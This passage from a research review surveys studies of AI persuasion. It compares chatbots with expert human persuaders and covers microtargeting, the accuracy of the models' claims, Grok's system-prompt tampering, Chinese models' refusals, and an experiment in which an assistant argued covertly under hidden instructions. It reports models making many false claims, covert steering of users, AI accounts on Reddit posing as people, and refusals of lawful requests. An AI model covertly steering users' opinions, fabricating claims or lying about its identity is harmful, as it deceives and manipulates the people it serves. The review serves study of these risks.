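| Telling the large Llama model to make up information, compared with the ordinary information prompt | −0.7 (within chance) | −2.5 |

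Newer and larger commercial models were not reliably more truthful either. In the second experiment, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the small Llama model. That share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which was more than two years older than GPT-4.5.

If the false claims themselves persuade people, a rule that forces chatbots to be accurate would also make them less persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues lean towards the view that false claims accompany persuasion without causing it. Telling a model to fabricate did not make it more persuasive, and once they took the total number of claims into account, conditions with more false ones were no more persuasive. A model that has to produce 20 facts in nine minutes may make false claims because it runs out of accurate ones.

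The fabrication test is weak evidence, though. The instruction lowered accuracy by only 2.5 points, so the two versions of the bot were saying much the same things. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, by contrast, restricting GPT-4o to accurate arguments reduced its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds. The most likely reason for the difference is the subject. Plenty of true facts support either side of an argument about rail fares or carbon targets, but very few support a false theory. A chatbot can probably argue for an ordinary policy without lying, but persuading people of a hoax that way would be much harder.

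To estimate the combined effect of all the causes, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict which combinations of model, prompt, training and personal data would be most persuasive, then examined the 500 conversations it ranked highest. These moved opinion by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average conversation, and by 26.1 points among people who had started out opposed. They contained an average of 22.5 claims, of which 30% were inaccurate, or nearly seven inaccurate claims per conversation. The average conversation contained 5.6 claims, of which 16% were inaccurate, or about one.

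### A ranking of seven later models

The 19 models dated from May 2025 or earlier. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven commercial models, most of them newer, on 19,145 Americans in August and November 2025. They tested persuasion on two issues, a $15 federal minimum wage and cheaper in-state college tuition for illegal immigrants. Their main measure is the share of people who take the bot's side, so their figures look larger than those of Hackenburg and colleagues, and the two sets are not comparable.

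Chen and colleagues also compared chatbots with campaign videos. On immigration, a video of 30 to 60 seconds raised support by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so they used a result from an earlier experiment. The advertisement in that experiment had an effect of 9.7 points, which fell to 5.9 after they adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The chatbots had an effect of 13.6 points.

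Only the immigration result comes from a proper randomised comparison, which was between a short video and a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote more than 600 words. It shows that a conversation is more persuasive than an advertisement among people who sit through either. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, using an older Claude model, found no clear difference between AI and human persuasion, so newer models may well have become more persuasive.

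In November, Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first with an effect of 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 (15.6), Gemini 3 (14.7) and Grok 4 (11.8). An earlier Claude model had also led in August. Claude's lead over Grok is solid, but its lead over GPT-5 is less certain, since on the minimum wage, where the estimates are most precise, the gap was only about 2 points and could be due to chance. All four models persuaded more people when they argued for the liberal position than for the conservative one. But in November each bot argued against the participant's existing view, so the two positions had different audiences, and conservatives in this sample may have been easier to persuade.

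Chen and colleagues gave half of the bots the information prompt that had worked best for Hackenburg and colleagues. The prompt made no difference overall, and it made OpenAI's models less persuasive.

| Model | Plain prompt, effect in percentage points | Information prompt, effect in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| *August 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 | 19.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 | 18.2 |
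| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 | 12.7 |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 | 15.6 |
| *November 2025* | | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the information prompt helps Claude and Grok and hurts GPT. The harm to GPT is clear, since it was large and appeared in both experiments. The gains for Claude and Grok in August were under a point, too small to tell from chance. In the table, the models' ranking also depends on the prompt. GPT-5 did as well with plain instructions as Claude did at its best, but it came last with the information prompt.

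To find out why, they had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten strategies that a smaller model had identified by reading samples. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not shift people's views any further. Conversations in which the bot urged a concrete action, such as calling a state representative, had the largest shifts, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain prompt. Conversations in which the bot challenged or rebutted the user had small shifts. Cause could easily run the other way, because a bot has more to rebut when the user is resisting, and suggesting a phone call is more natural when the user has started to agree.

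Even so, the result is a problem for the theory that models persuade by supplying facts. The information prompt led the models to cite more evidence but did not make them more persuasive overall. Perhaps new facts add less on two familiar issues than on 707 positions, many of them obscure. Or later models may already use about as many facts as a reader can absorb. Chen and colleagues did not count claims, so their data cannot show whether either explanation is right. Together, the two studies show that a prompt that works on one model may fail on another, and that a safety test with a single prompt could badly underestimate how persuasive a model can be.

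### Tailoring the message to the person

Microtargeting means fitting a message to the known traits of an individual or small group. It became notorious after reports that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had used it in the 2016 Brexit referendum and US presidential election. Language models make it cheap, because they can write a different message for every voter.

Early experiments gave conflicting results on whether tailoring messages to their readers makes them more persuasive. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) found, across four studies with 1,788 participants, that messages ChatGPT had matched to people's psychological profiles had more influence than unmatched ones (*The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*). Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) reported a similar advantage for political advertisements matched to personality (*The persuasive effects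 of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence*). But Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) gave GPT-4 people's demographic and political details and found that its tailored messages were no more persuasive than its generic ones (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*).

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. Dalmiere and colleagues report that the odds of persuasion were 81.2% higher for GPT-4 with personal information than for a human without it. If the human had a 50% chance of persuading someone, GPT-4's chance would be 64.4%. This comparison changes both the debater and the data, so the figure does not measure the effect of tailoring alone.

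The 19-model study was large enough to measure the effect of personalisation precisely. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods: putting the participant's starting opinion and reasons into the prompt, training models on personalised conversations, and giving the reward model details such as age, party and political knowledge. Pooled across the three methods, personalisation added 0.43 points (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5 points, an improvement of about 5%. Each method added less than one point.

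Most experiments are too small to detect an effect of 0.43 points. In their largest comparison, with more than 25,000 participants, the margin of error was about 0.4 points either way. With a tenth as many people, it would have been about 1.2 points, and an effect of 0.43 would have been indistinguishable from zero. The null results are therefore compatible with the small positive one. The larger effects in the early studies need another explanation, and there are several candidates.

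One explanation is what the researchers measured. In some of the studies by Matz and colleagues, participants judged how persuasive or effective a message was, and people can admire a message without changing their minds. For this reason, *Sensed but Not Told* (2026), a study of chatbots that adapt to a user's bodily signals, treats perceived persuasiveness and attitude change as separate outcomes. It cites experiments on charitable giving in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but didn't consistently change how much they gave. Matz and colleagues also found effects on willingness to pay or donate, so this can't be the full explanation.

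The measured benefit of tailoring also depends on what tailored messages are compared with. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale* (2026) tested donation appeals that were tailored to the reader, generic, or tailored to the wrong sort of person. The wrongly tailored appeals did worst in both of its studies, but correctly tailored appeals beat generic ones in only one. An experiment that compares matched messages with mismatched ones will therefore tend to exaggerate the benefit of tailoring, because part of the gap comes from the harm done by a bad match. A campaign with poor data could do worse by tailoring its appeals than by sending everybody the same one.

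In a conversation, even a generic chatbot with no prior information about a person tailors its arguments, because it reads the person's objections and answers them. Hackenburg and colleagues measured the value of having personal information in advance, but much of that information comes out in the first few messages anyway. A single letter or advertisement cannot adjust in this way, so advance data could help more there, although Hackenburg and Margetts tested written messages and still found no benefit.

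Microtargeting may add little because people are more alike than microtargeters assume. Suppose one argument for a policy moves everyone by about 8 points and another moves everyone by about 5. The best plan is to send everyone the first, and personal data adds nothing. Tailoring helps only if the second argument works better than the first on some identifiable group. Hackenburg and colleagues interpret the small effect they found as support for theories in which people differ only slightly in how they respond to arguments.

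Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) tested two explanations of persuasion in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. The first is that messages work better when they fit the receiver's traits and beliefs. The second is that people change their minds more when they engage actively with an argument, as they must in a conversation. Every version the researchers tried moved opinion, but neither tailored messages nor conversations were much more persuasive than a single generic message.

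Hackenburg and colleagues agree about tailoring but not about interaction. In their experiments, a conversation with GPT-4o moved opinion by 2.9 points more than a 200-word message from the same model, and with GPT-4.5 the difference was 3.6 points. Their samples were much larger, which may be enough to explain the disagreement. Interaction may also not be the cause of the difference, since nine minutes of conversation contain many more facts than 200 words do, and the researchers did not test a written message as long as a conversation.

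All of these experiments lasted minutes, and a chatbot that someone uses every day could learn far more about that person than a survey reveals. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) followed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile from a long questionnaire, and a third's received no personal information. The chatbots gave personal advice rather than discussing politics, but advice is also an attempt to influence what someone does.

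People in all three groups felt closer to the chatbot over the week and found it more competent, and personalisation made no difference to either. After the first session, both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than the control group, by 0.35 and 0.41 standard deviations. The researchers suggest that a chatbot feels presumptuous if it seems to know you too soon. That could be right for the questionnaire group, but it doesn't fit the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day and differed from the control only in its instructions to personalise. Those instructions may have made its advice worse or its manner more irritating. The gap with the control group narrowed over the week, especially for the questionnaire group.

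Memory may matter more for what people disclose. Participants in every group disclosed more personal details over time, and the number rose faster among those whose chatbot remembered them, although they did not report confiding in it any more than the others did. This finding was exploratory and the difference was small. If it holds up, an operator who wanted personal data would not need to buy it, because users would supply it without noticing. It is still unknown whether months of such data would make a chatbot better at changing political opinions. Velez and colleagues let participants in every group of their eight-week experiment bring over preferences from their usual assistants, so their results cannot show what the personal data added.

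## Language models compared with human persuaders

Campaigns and charities already pay people to argue for them, so a persuasive chatbot changes little unless it is more persuasive than those people or costs less. For several years, experiments could not show whether chatbots were more persuasive, partly because most of the human persuaders in them were amateurs with no strong reason to try.

### The earlier comparisons

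*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The estimated difference was 0.02 standard deviations in the models' favour, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.09. Individual results varied far more than chance would explain, which is unsurprising because the studies range from GPT-3 writing short vaccination messages to Claude 3.7 Sonnet arguing about politics in live conversation. A single analysis meant to separate the effects of model, format and topic favoured conversations over one-off messages, but it also ranked GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4, which suggests that 12 data points were too few.

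Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) ran an early test against professionals, reported in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*. They showed 4,955 Americans short written arguments about vaccine mandates, deportations and whether US elections are rigged. Eight political consultants wrote some of the arguments and GPT-4 wrote the rest, sometimes role-playing as a committed Democrat or Republican. Role-playing as a supporter of the reader's own party made no clear difference to GPT-4's persuasiveness, though the researchers had expected it to help. Compared with GPT-4's ordinary messages, these messages were 1.2 points out of 100 more persuasive when arguing for a position and 1.3 points less persuasive when arguing against one, and both differences could be due to chance. GPT-4 may have imitated partisans poorly, since readers identified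 the party it was imitating only 46% of the time.

Without role-play, GPT-4 beat the consultants by 2 to 3 points. But it clearly won only on right-leaning messages, and all eight consultants were Democrats. They may be worse at arguing for positions they oppose, and writing 200-word arguments alone is not most consultants' usual work.

In *This House Debates AI*, Llama 3.1 405B won 51.2% of 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters and ranked sixth of the 21 competitors. Independent raters decided who won, so the win rate doesn't measure whether the raters changed their own minds.

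Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with paid laypeople in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. People took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned more for correct answers. In a chat window, either Claude or a human argued for the right answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. The human persuaders earned more when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. Claude's lead was wider when it argued for wrong answers, which quiz takers chose 45.7% of the time with Claude and 35.4% with a human.

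Claude's lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly a point with each later question, while the humans' performance held steady. Nearly all of Claude's decline came on questions where it was arguing for the wrong answer, so quiz takers were probably learning to distrust it. In a second experiment, DeepSeek v3 had no clear overall lead over the same human persuaders.

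### Four contests with skilled people

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (June 2026, revised November 2026) describes four experiments in which 6,923 members of the public had 18,978 conversations with either an AI or one of 295 human persuaders. The human experts had strong reasons to try and time to prepare. The researchers preregistered all four experiments, meaning that they published their plans before collecting data.

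The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions, such as whether to keep the monarchy or abolish the two-child benefit cap. A computer randomly matched each participant with a human persuader, a model arguing the same side, or a control model that discussed a non-political topic. Nobody told participants whether their partner was human. The persuasive conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers used several commercial models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each the information prompt that had worked best in the 19-model study.

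The experts could choose their issues, research them in advance and compete for bonuses of £1,000. The debaters also held about five practice conversations each. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and received the issues a week ahead.

| Human persuaders | Who they were | Models' lead, in points on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Ordinary members of an online research panel | 8.2 |
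| Tournament winners | Laypeople who came through a four-round online persuasion contest | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | World championship competitors | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm, typically with about 10,000 career conversations each | 5.9 |

The models moved opinion by 12.9 points relative to the control conversation, so the debaters must have moved it by about 8. The models were therefore roughly one and a half times as persuasive as some of the best debaters in the world, at least in this format. The 12.9-point figure is an average over several models, and a campaign would presumably pick the most persuasive one, which was consistently Claude Opus 4.6.

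The canvassers moved opinion by 6.9 points, surprisingly close to the result for the tournament winners, who were amateurs but had proved themselves in online persuasion. The canvassers' experience of ten thousand conversations seems to have given them little advantage in typed ones. Either canvassing experience adds less than expected, or much of what canvassers learn doesn't help in a text chat.

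### Coaching the humans and slowing the models

The researchers ran two tests to find out why the models won. In the first, they gave the debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them, review their own results and see what the AI would have said at key moments. Coaching narrowed the gap but did not close it.

In the second test, the researchers held the models' messages to 51 words, the debaters' average in the first experiment, and delayed each reply to match the debaters' average of 92 seconds. Under these limits, the models and the coached debaters tied.

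Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the target every day. Let *E* be the debaters' average message length, *M*ₜ the model's average up to day *t*, and *p*ₜ the share of the planned conversations already collected. The new target was:

ℓₜ = (*E* − *p*ₜ*M*ₜ) / (1 − *p*ₜ)

Suppose a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations. Its target for the rest would be (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the final average back to 51.

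The limits cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across the groups of humans and models, average claim density accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasion. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers could no longer detect a difference between human and AI persuaders. Participants' ratings also fit this explanation. The limits lowered ratings of the partner's arguments and of how much participants had learned by about 12 points each, but ratings of feeling understood and of enjoying the conversation fell by only 6 or 7.

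This is good evidence that the models win by saying more, but weaker evidence that the additional facts are what persuade people. The limits changed length, speed and claims all at once, and a longer message also has room to explain a point or answer a second objection. Speed and length may not explain the whole of the original 4.6-point lead, because the tie was against coached debaters. A slowed-down model might still have beaten debaters who had never seen the coaching tool.

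The chat interface also limited how much the human persuaders could write. They could not type while they waited for a reply, and the researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human conversations. If the volume of text matters most in persuasion, these rules put people at a disadvantage. A real campaign would give its staff prepared answers to paste in. Nobody has yet tested how much of their lead the models would keep if human persuaders could do this.

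### Raising money for Save the Children

The fourth experiment measured donations. The researchers worked with AppcoUK, a canvassing firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the researchers had instructed to share concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a conversation of about ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

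In the revised analysis, the model raised the average donation by 21.3 pence relative to the control conversation, and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. In the June version, the increases were 17.2 and 6.4 pence. The headline claim that AI was more than three times as effective comes from dividing the model's effect by the canvassers' effect, which is small and uncertain. In the June version, the canvassers' effect could have been anywhere from zero to nearly 13 pence. The difference between the two effects is more reliable. In June it was 10.8 pence, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1 pence.

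Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the experiment's results are overstated, because giving away a fraction of a pound may have little to do with real donation decisions. The firm's own record supports this objection. Its 22,583 real donors gave an average of about £36 out of money they already thought of as theirs, whereas the participants were deciding what to do with a bonus they had just received. The experiment does show that the models' advantage extends beyond survey ratings, but it doesn't show what would happen if a charity replaced its canvassers with models.

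### What was left months later

In September 2026 the researchers invited everyone back for a follow-up survey, which they had not preregistered. For most people, five to ten months had passed. The models' effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, about 15% of the original. The human persuaders' effects had also faded substantially. Any remaining difference between the models' effect and the humans' must have been small, unless some of the humans' arguments had backfired.

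About four and a half months later, participants in the donation experiment received another £1 and the same choice. The earlier conversation had no detectable effect on how much they gave. This may matter less to a fundraiser, whose charity keeps the first donation, than to someone trying to build lasting support for a policy.

### Beyond the chat window

All of these conversations were typed. People speak much faster than they type, so if the models are more persuasive because they say more, their advantage over humans should be smaller on the telephone or at the door. Face-to-face contact also lets people build rapport and draw on their personal standing, but how much this helps is uncertain. The researchers cite large recent studies in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and adding skilled, non-judgemental listening to video conversations did not make them more persuasive.

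The persuaders were also strangers to the people they talked to. Much persuasion happens between friends, or between doctors and patients, and a short message from someone you trust may persuade you more than 37 facts from a stranger. The experiments did not include experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians, some of whom may be more persuasive than debaters.

The participants were paid and had agreed to a conversation in advance. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls such studies "easy-mode persuasion" and points out that a real canvasser first has to stop the door from closing. Getting a stranger to stop and listen is probably a large part of a canvasser's skill, but neither side had to do it in this experiment, so the comparison with professionals did not measure it.

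Linch describes a test outside the laboratory in which researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue with them. The accounts ranked at about the 98th percentile of users for changing minds, and their readers were not paid to take part. But visitors to that forum have asked for an argument, and the accounts lied about who was speaking, with one posing as a rape victim. The result therefore reflects both skill at arguing and the authority of invented personal experience. Linch thinks the lying made the test more realistic, because people who misuse these systems will lie too.

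Linch nonetheless rates current AI between an average person and an average professional at persuasion in the broadest sense, which includes building relationships and holding a crowd's attention. This is compatible with the experiments, because a model can beat champions at typed argument and still be mediocre at most of what a good politician does.

### Who would gain power

The researchers who ran the four contests describe two opposed predictions. In the first, those who already have influence gain more, because large companies, political campaigns and states can get the most capable systems and use them most widely. Even if every side had the same model, its maker could favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. In the second, cheap advocacy helps people who could never afford a skilled advocate, such as someone without a lawyer in court, a small charity or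 a group of local activists. The public might also become better informed, since the models rely heavily on facts. That depends on whether the facts are true, and some models in the experiments were more accurate than the human persuaders while others were far less accurate. It also depends on what the AI replaces, because much ordinary campaigning is selective or misleading too.

On skill, the evidence favours the second prediction. The winning models were commercial products with a written prompt and no special training in persuasion, so a tenants' association could use much the same models as a national party. Reaching an audience is harder. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods. At those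 rates, persuading 10,000 voters would still cost the association at least $480,000, and a richer opponent could save money the same way. If both sides argue equally well, the one that reaches more people has the advantage. Cheap advocacy should therefore help most where someone already has an audience, as a litigant does before a judge.

A small example already shows the makers' leverage. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-5.2 to promote conspiracy theories, it usually argued against them. Few people would object to that, but a company could use the same means to withhold its model from one side of an ordinary political dispute. Open-weight models limit this power because their makers cannot withdraw them once people have downloaded them. Llama 3.1 405B, which was competitive with experienced debaters, is an open-weight model. The leading companies' leverage will depend on how far their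 models stay ahead of the ones anybody can download.

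## Quiet steering by those who control a chatbot

A company that decides which positions its model will argue for can also slant the ordinary answers that everyone gets. It can do this through the training text, the post-training or the system prompt, by directing the model to favoured sources when it searches the web, or by having it refuse to discuss a subject. A government can push a company to do any of this, and can also influence the training text without the company's help.

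### Grok and its system prompt

The best-documented case is Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Grok answers questions in public on X, Musk's social network, and by early 2025 users were asking it to referee their arguments, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone changed the system prompt of the version of Grok that replies on X. xAI later said that an employee had directed the chatbot to give a specific response on a political topic, the Associated Press reported in *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus…* (2025). The topic was an alleged "white genocide" in South Africa. Musk has often made similar accusations, which the South African government strongly denies. That week, the Trump administration had brought a small group of white South Africans to the United States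 as refugees.

For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to almost any question. When a baseball podcast asked for a shortstop's statistics, Grok supplied them and then went on about attacks on white farmers, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025). Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, sent it a dog show photo, asked "is this true?" and also got an answer about South Africa. Chatbots normally vary their answers, but Grok kept making nearly identical points, so Golbeck concluded that someone had planted the response and had made it appear far more often than intended. When a user asked Grok why it was obsessed with the topic, it replied that its creators at xAI had instructed it to be, SpaceDaily reported. That reply alone is weak evidence, because models often give false explanations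 of their behavior, but xAI soon confirmed that there had been an instruction.

xAI explained the change nearly two days later, calling it unauthorised and saying that the employee had got around its review process. It promised to publish Grok's system prompts, tighten the review and set up a 24-hour monitoring team. Outsiders can't check whether the employee acted alone. In February, another change to the prompt had briefly stopped Grok from naming Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation, and xAI had blamed an employee then too.

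Other changes to Grok were company policy. The New York Times loaded xAI's system prompts from different dates and put 41 political questions to each version, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*. By 11 July 2025, more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially those about government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which lacked these instructions, gave much more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT or Gemini. The prompt evidently caused much of the slant, but xAI had limited control over the result. After xAI instructed Grok in early July to be "politically incorrect", the chatbot praised Hitler and called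 itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and temporarily withdrew the instruction.

Some changes to Grok followed complaints from Musk. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) reports that when Grok named misinformation and disinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilisation, Musk promised to "fix that by morning", and the answer changed to low fertility rates. Users also found that a later model, Grok 4, searched for Musk's posts before answering political questions, without being asked. *Grok 4 Cited Elon Musk to Answer Political Questions* reports that xAI appears to have removed this behaviour by quietly changing the system prompt. It is unclear whether the behaviour came from training or from a hidden instruction.

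People noticed all this because Grok posts in public and the slant was crude. A subtler instruction to a chatbot that talks with users in private could go unnoticed for much longer.

### What Chinese models will not discuss

Rules China issued in 2023 require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Companies must pass a security assessment and register before they offer a service to the public. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

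Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, in most cases 100 times each. Asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 3% of the time. DeepSeek's answers were also completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Unlike a refusal, this answer might not alert a user that something was missing.

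Censored training text alone does not seem to explain why Chinese models avoid these subjects. When Pan and Xu also asked the questions in English, each model's refusal rate differed much less between languages than refusal rates differed between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so a general lack of ability does not explain it either. ChatGLM, the one Chinese model released before the rules took effect, refused least, but it also came out of a university setting. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that the rules caused the refusals.

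In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test on newer models. They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the cities and the name of the government. The table shows how often the models refused these requests in English.

| Models | Request concerns China | Foreign democracy | Invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
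| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| Two small open-weight models, one from each country | 36.8% | 22.2% | 22.2% |

The Chinese model Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city, but for Chinese cities it refused and pointed the user to official channels. The Chinese models were also more willing to help people express an opinion than to help them organise, even in support of the government. They refused 24% of requests to express a pro-government view and 54% of requests to mobilise people behind one. Earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media similarly tolerated much criticism but removed posts that could bring people together. The models are less selective, since they also refused 42% of requests to criticise a government without organising anyone.

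In 23% of their answers to political requests in Chinese, the models deflected instead of refusing, for instance by recommending official channels or hedging until the answer was of little use. In English, they did so in 2% of answers. Counting only refusals would therefore understate the censorship that Chinese speakers encounter.

The American models' reluctance about China shows that regulation at home can't be the whole explanation. Their developers may have made them cautious about requests that could put a user in danger, though the experiment doesn't test this. Not all models treat China as a special case. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tested 19 models with 50 factual claims critical of China, such as the claim that the army violently suppressed the Tiananmen protests of 1989. Ten of the models complied with requests about these claims nearly as often as with requests about harmless ones.

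How many people a restriction affects depends on where the company puts it. A filter on the company's own service affects only the people who use that service. A restriction in the model's trained parameters is present in every copy, including copies that foreign firms build into their own products. Liu, Yu and colleagues could not distinguish between these two kinds of restriction.

### State media in the training text

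A government can also influence models it does not regulate. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, searched a large public collection of web text for passages from articles that the Chinese state had scripted or distributed. They found long matching passages in about 3.1 million documents, which is 1.64% of the Chinese-language part and about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share was between 3% and 24%, depending on the subject. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still collect most of the material.

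To see what such text does to a model, the researchers trained an open-weight Llama model further on state-scripted news. After 6,400 articles, almost 80% of its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's. After 64,000 articles, its answers described China as a democracy, where the original model's had described it as an autocracy. Training on other Chinese web text also made the answers more favourable, but less so, which suggests that the scripted news had an effect beyond that of training on Chinese text.

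Commercial models show a pattern consistent with this. Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 the same questions about Chinese politics in Chinese and in English, translated the answers into one language and had people compare them without knowing which was which. The raters judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to the government 75% of the time, against about 50% for questions on other subjects. Across 37 countries with a language spoken mostly within their borders, models also tended to describe the government more favourably in that language where the press was less free. This is only a correlation, and the companies do not disclose their training text. Waight and colleagues believe the influence has so far been unintentional, but they worry governments will now pursue it on purpose.

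### Default opinions and writing assistants

Models also express political preferences that nobody has deliberately given them. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent, and persuasive*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 31 models answer survey questions as if they were American voters. Many looked fairly moderate on average only because their strong views on different issues cancelled out. Mistral Nemo, for example, was strongly liberal on abortion and immigration but strongly conservative on gun control and the police.

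The researchers then asked 1,500 Americans four policy questions each. For each question, they randomly chose whether the person would first talk for at least three minutes with a chatbot whose model gave extreme answers on the subject. They did not tell the chatbot to persuade anyone, and two-thirds of people's messages were requests for information. People who used the chatbot were still about 5 percentage points more likely to give the same answer as the model. The effect was 7 points on immigration and 8 on the police. It did not clearly depend on people's interest in politics, how much news they followed or how familiar they were with chatbots.

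Some of this effect may come from learning anything at all about a policy, rather than from the model's slant. People without a chatbot typically answered in 16 seconds, while those with one took almost four minutes. A comparison with a chatbot that leaned the other way would help settle this.

A writing assistant can influence people without any conversation. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2024) had 2,582 people write about public issues, such as the death penalty and whether felons should vote. Some received autocomplete suggestions that favoured one side. In a survey afterwards, these participants' views had moved towards that side, and most had not noticed the bias. Warning them about it made no difference, according to Scientific American. The suggestions also changed opinions more than ready-written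 arguments did, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*.

A likely reason is that people come to believe what they have written themselves. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said of an earlier experiment that co-writing "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded" (AIhub, *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, 2023).

In both the chatbot and autocomplete experiments, the researchers chose the subject. Outside an experiment, someone may use an assistant for months without mentioning the death penalty.

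### Eight weeks of hidden advocacy

Velez and colleagues tested what happens when users choose their own subjects. They built an assistant with web search, voice and image features, and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 participants into three groups. For the next eight weeks, 1,422 used an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income, and 1,106 used the same assistant without that instruction. The other 632 also used the assistant without the instruction, and had one overt conversation about basic income at the end. Everyone received $4 for each week with at least ten conversations.

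The hidden instruction was one paragraph in the system prompt. It told the model to watch for talk of jobs, money, taxes, automation, poverty or welfare, and to add one or two sentences for or against basic income, at most once per conversation and only where they fitted naturally. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it and it comes up easily in talk about work and money.

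There were still few opportunities to mention basic income, and after five weeks only a third of the stealth group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added an economics story to every user's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page. By the end, 60% of the stealth group had seen at least one mention.

| | Eight weeks of stealth persuasion | One overt conversation |
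|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations (95% confidence interval) | 0.034 (0.00 to 0.07) | 0.36 (0.31 to 0.41) |
| Effect in points on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in the share taking the chatbot's side on a hypothetical ballot proposal, in percentage points | 1 (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 (17 to 25) |

The stealth effect only just differs from zero, and the weekly surveys showed no sign that it was building up.

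The figure of 0.034 is an average over the whole stealth group, including people with whom the assistant never argued. To estimate the effect on the people it did reach, the researchers divided by the increase in exposure:

effect on those reached = effect of assignment / increase in exposure = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07

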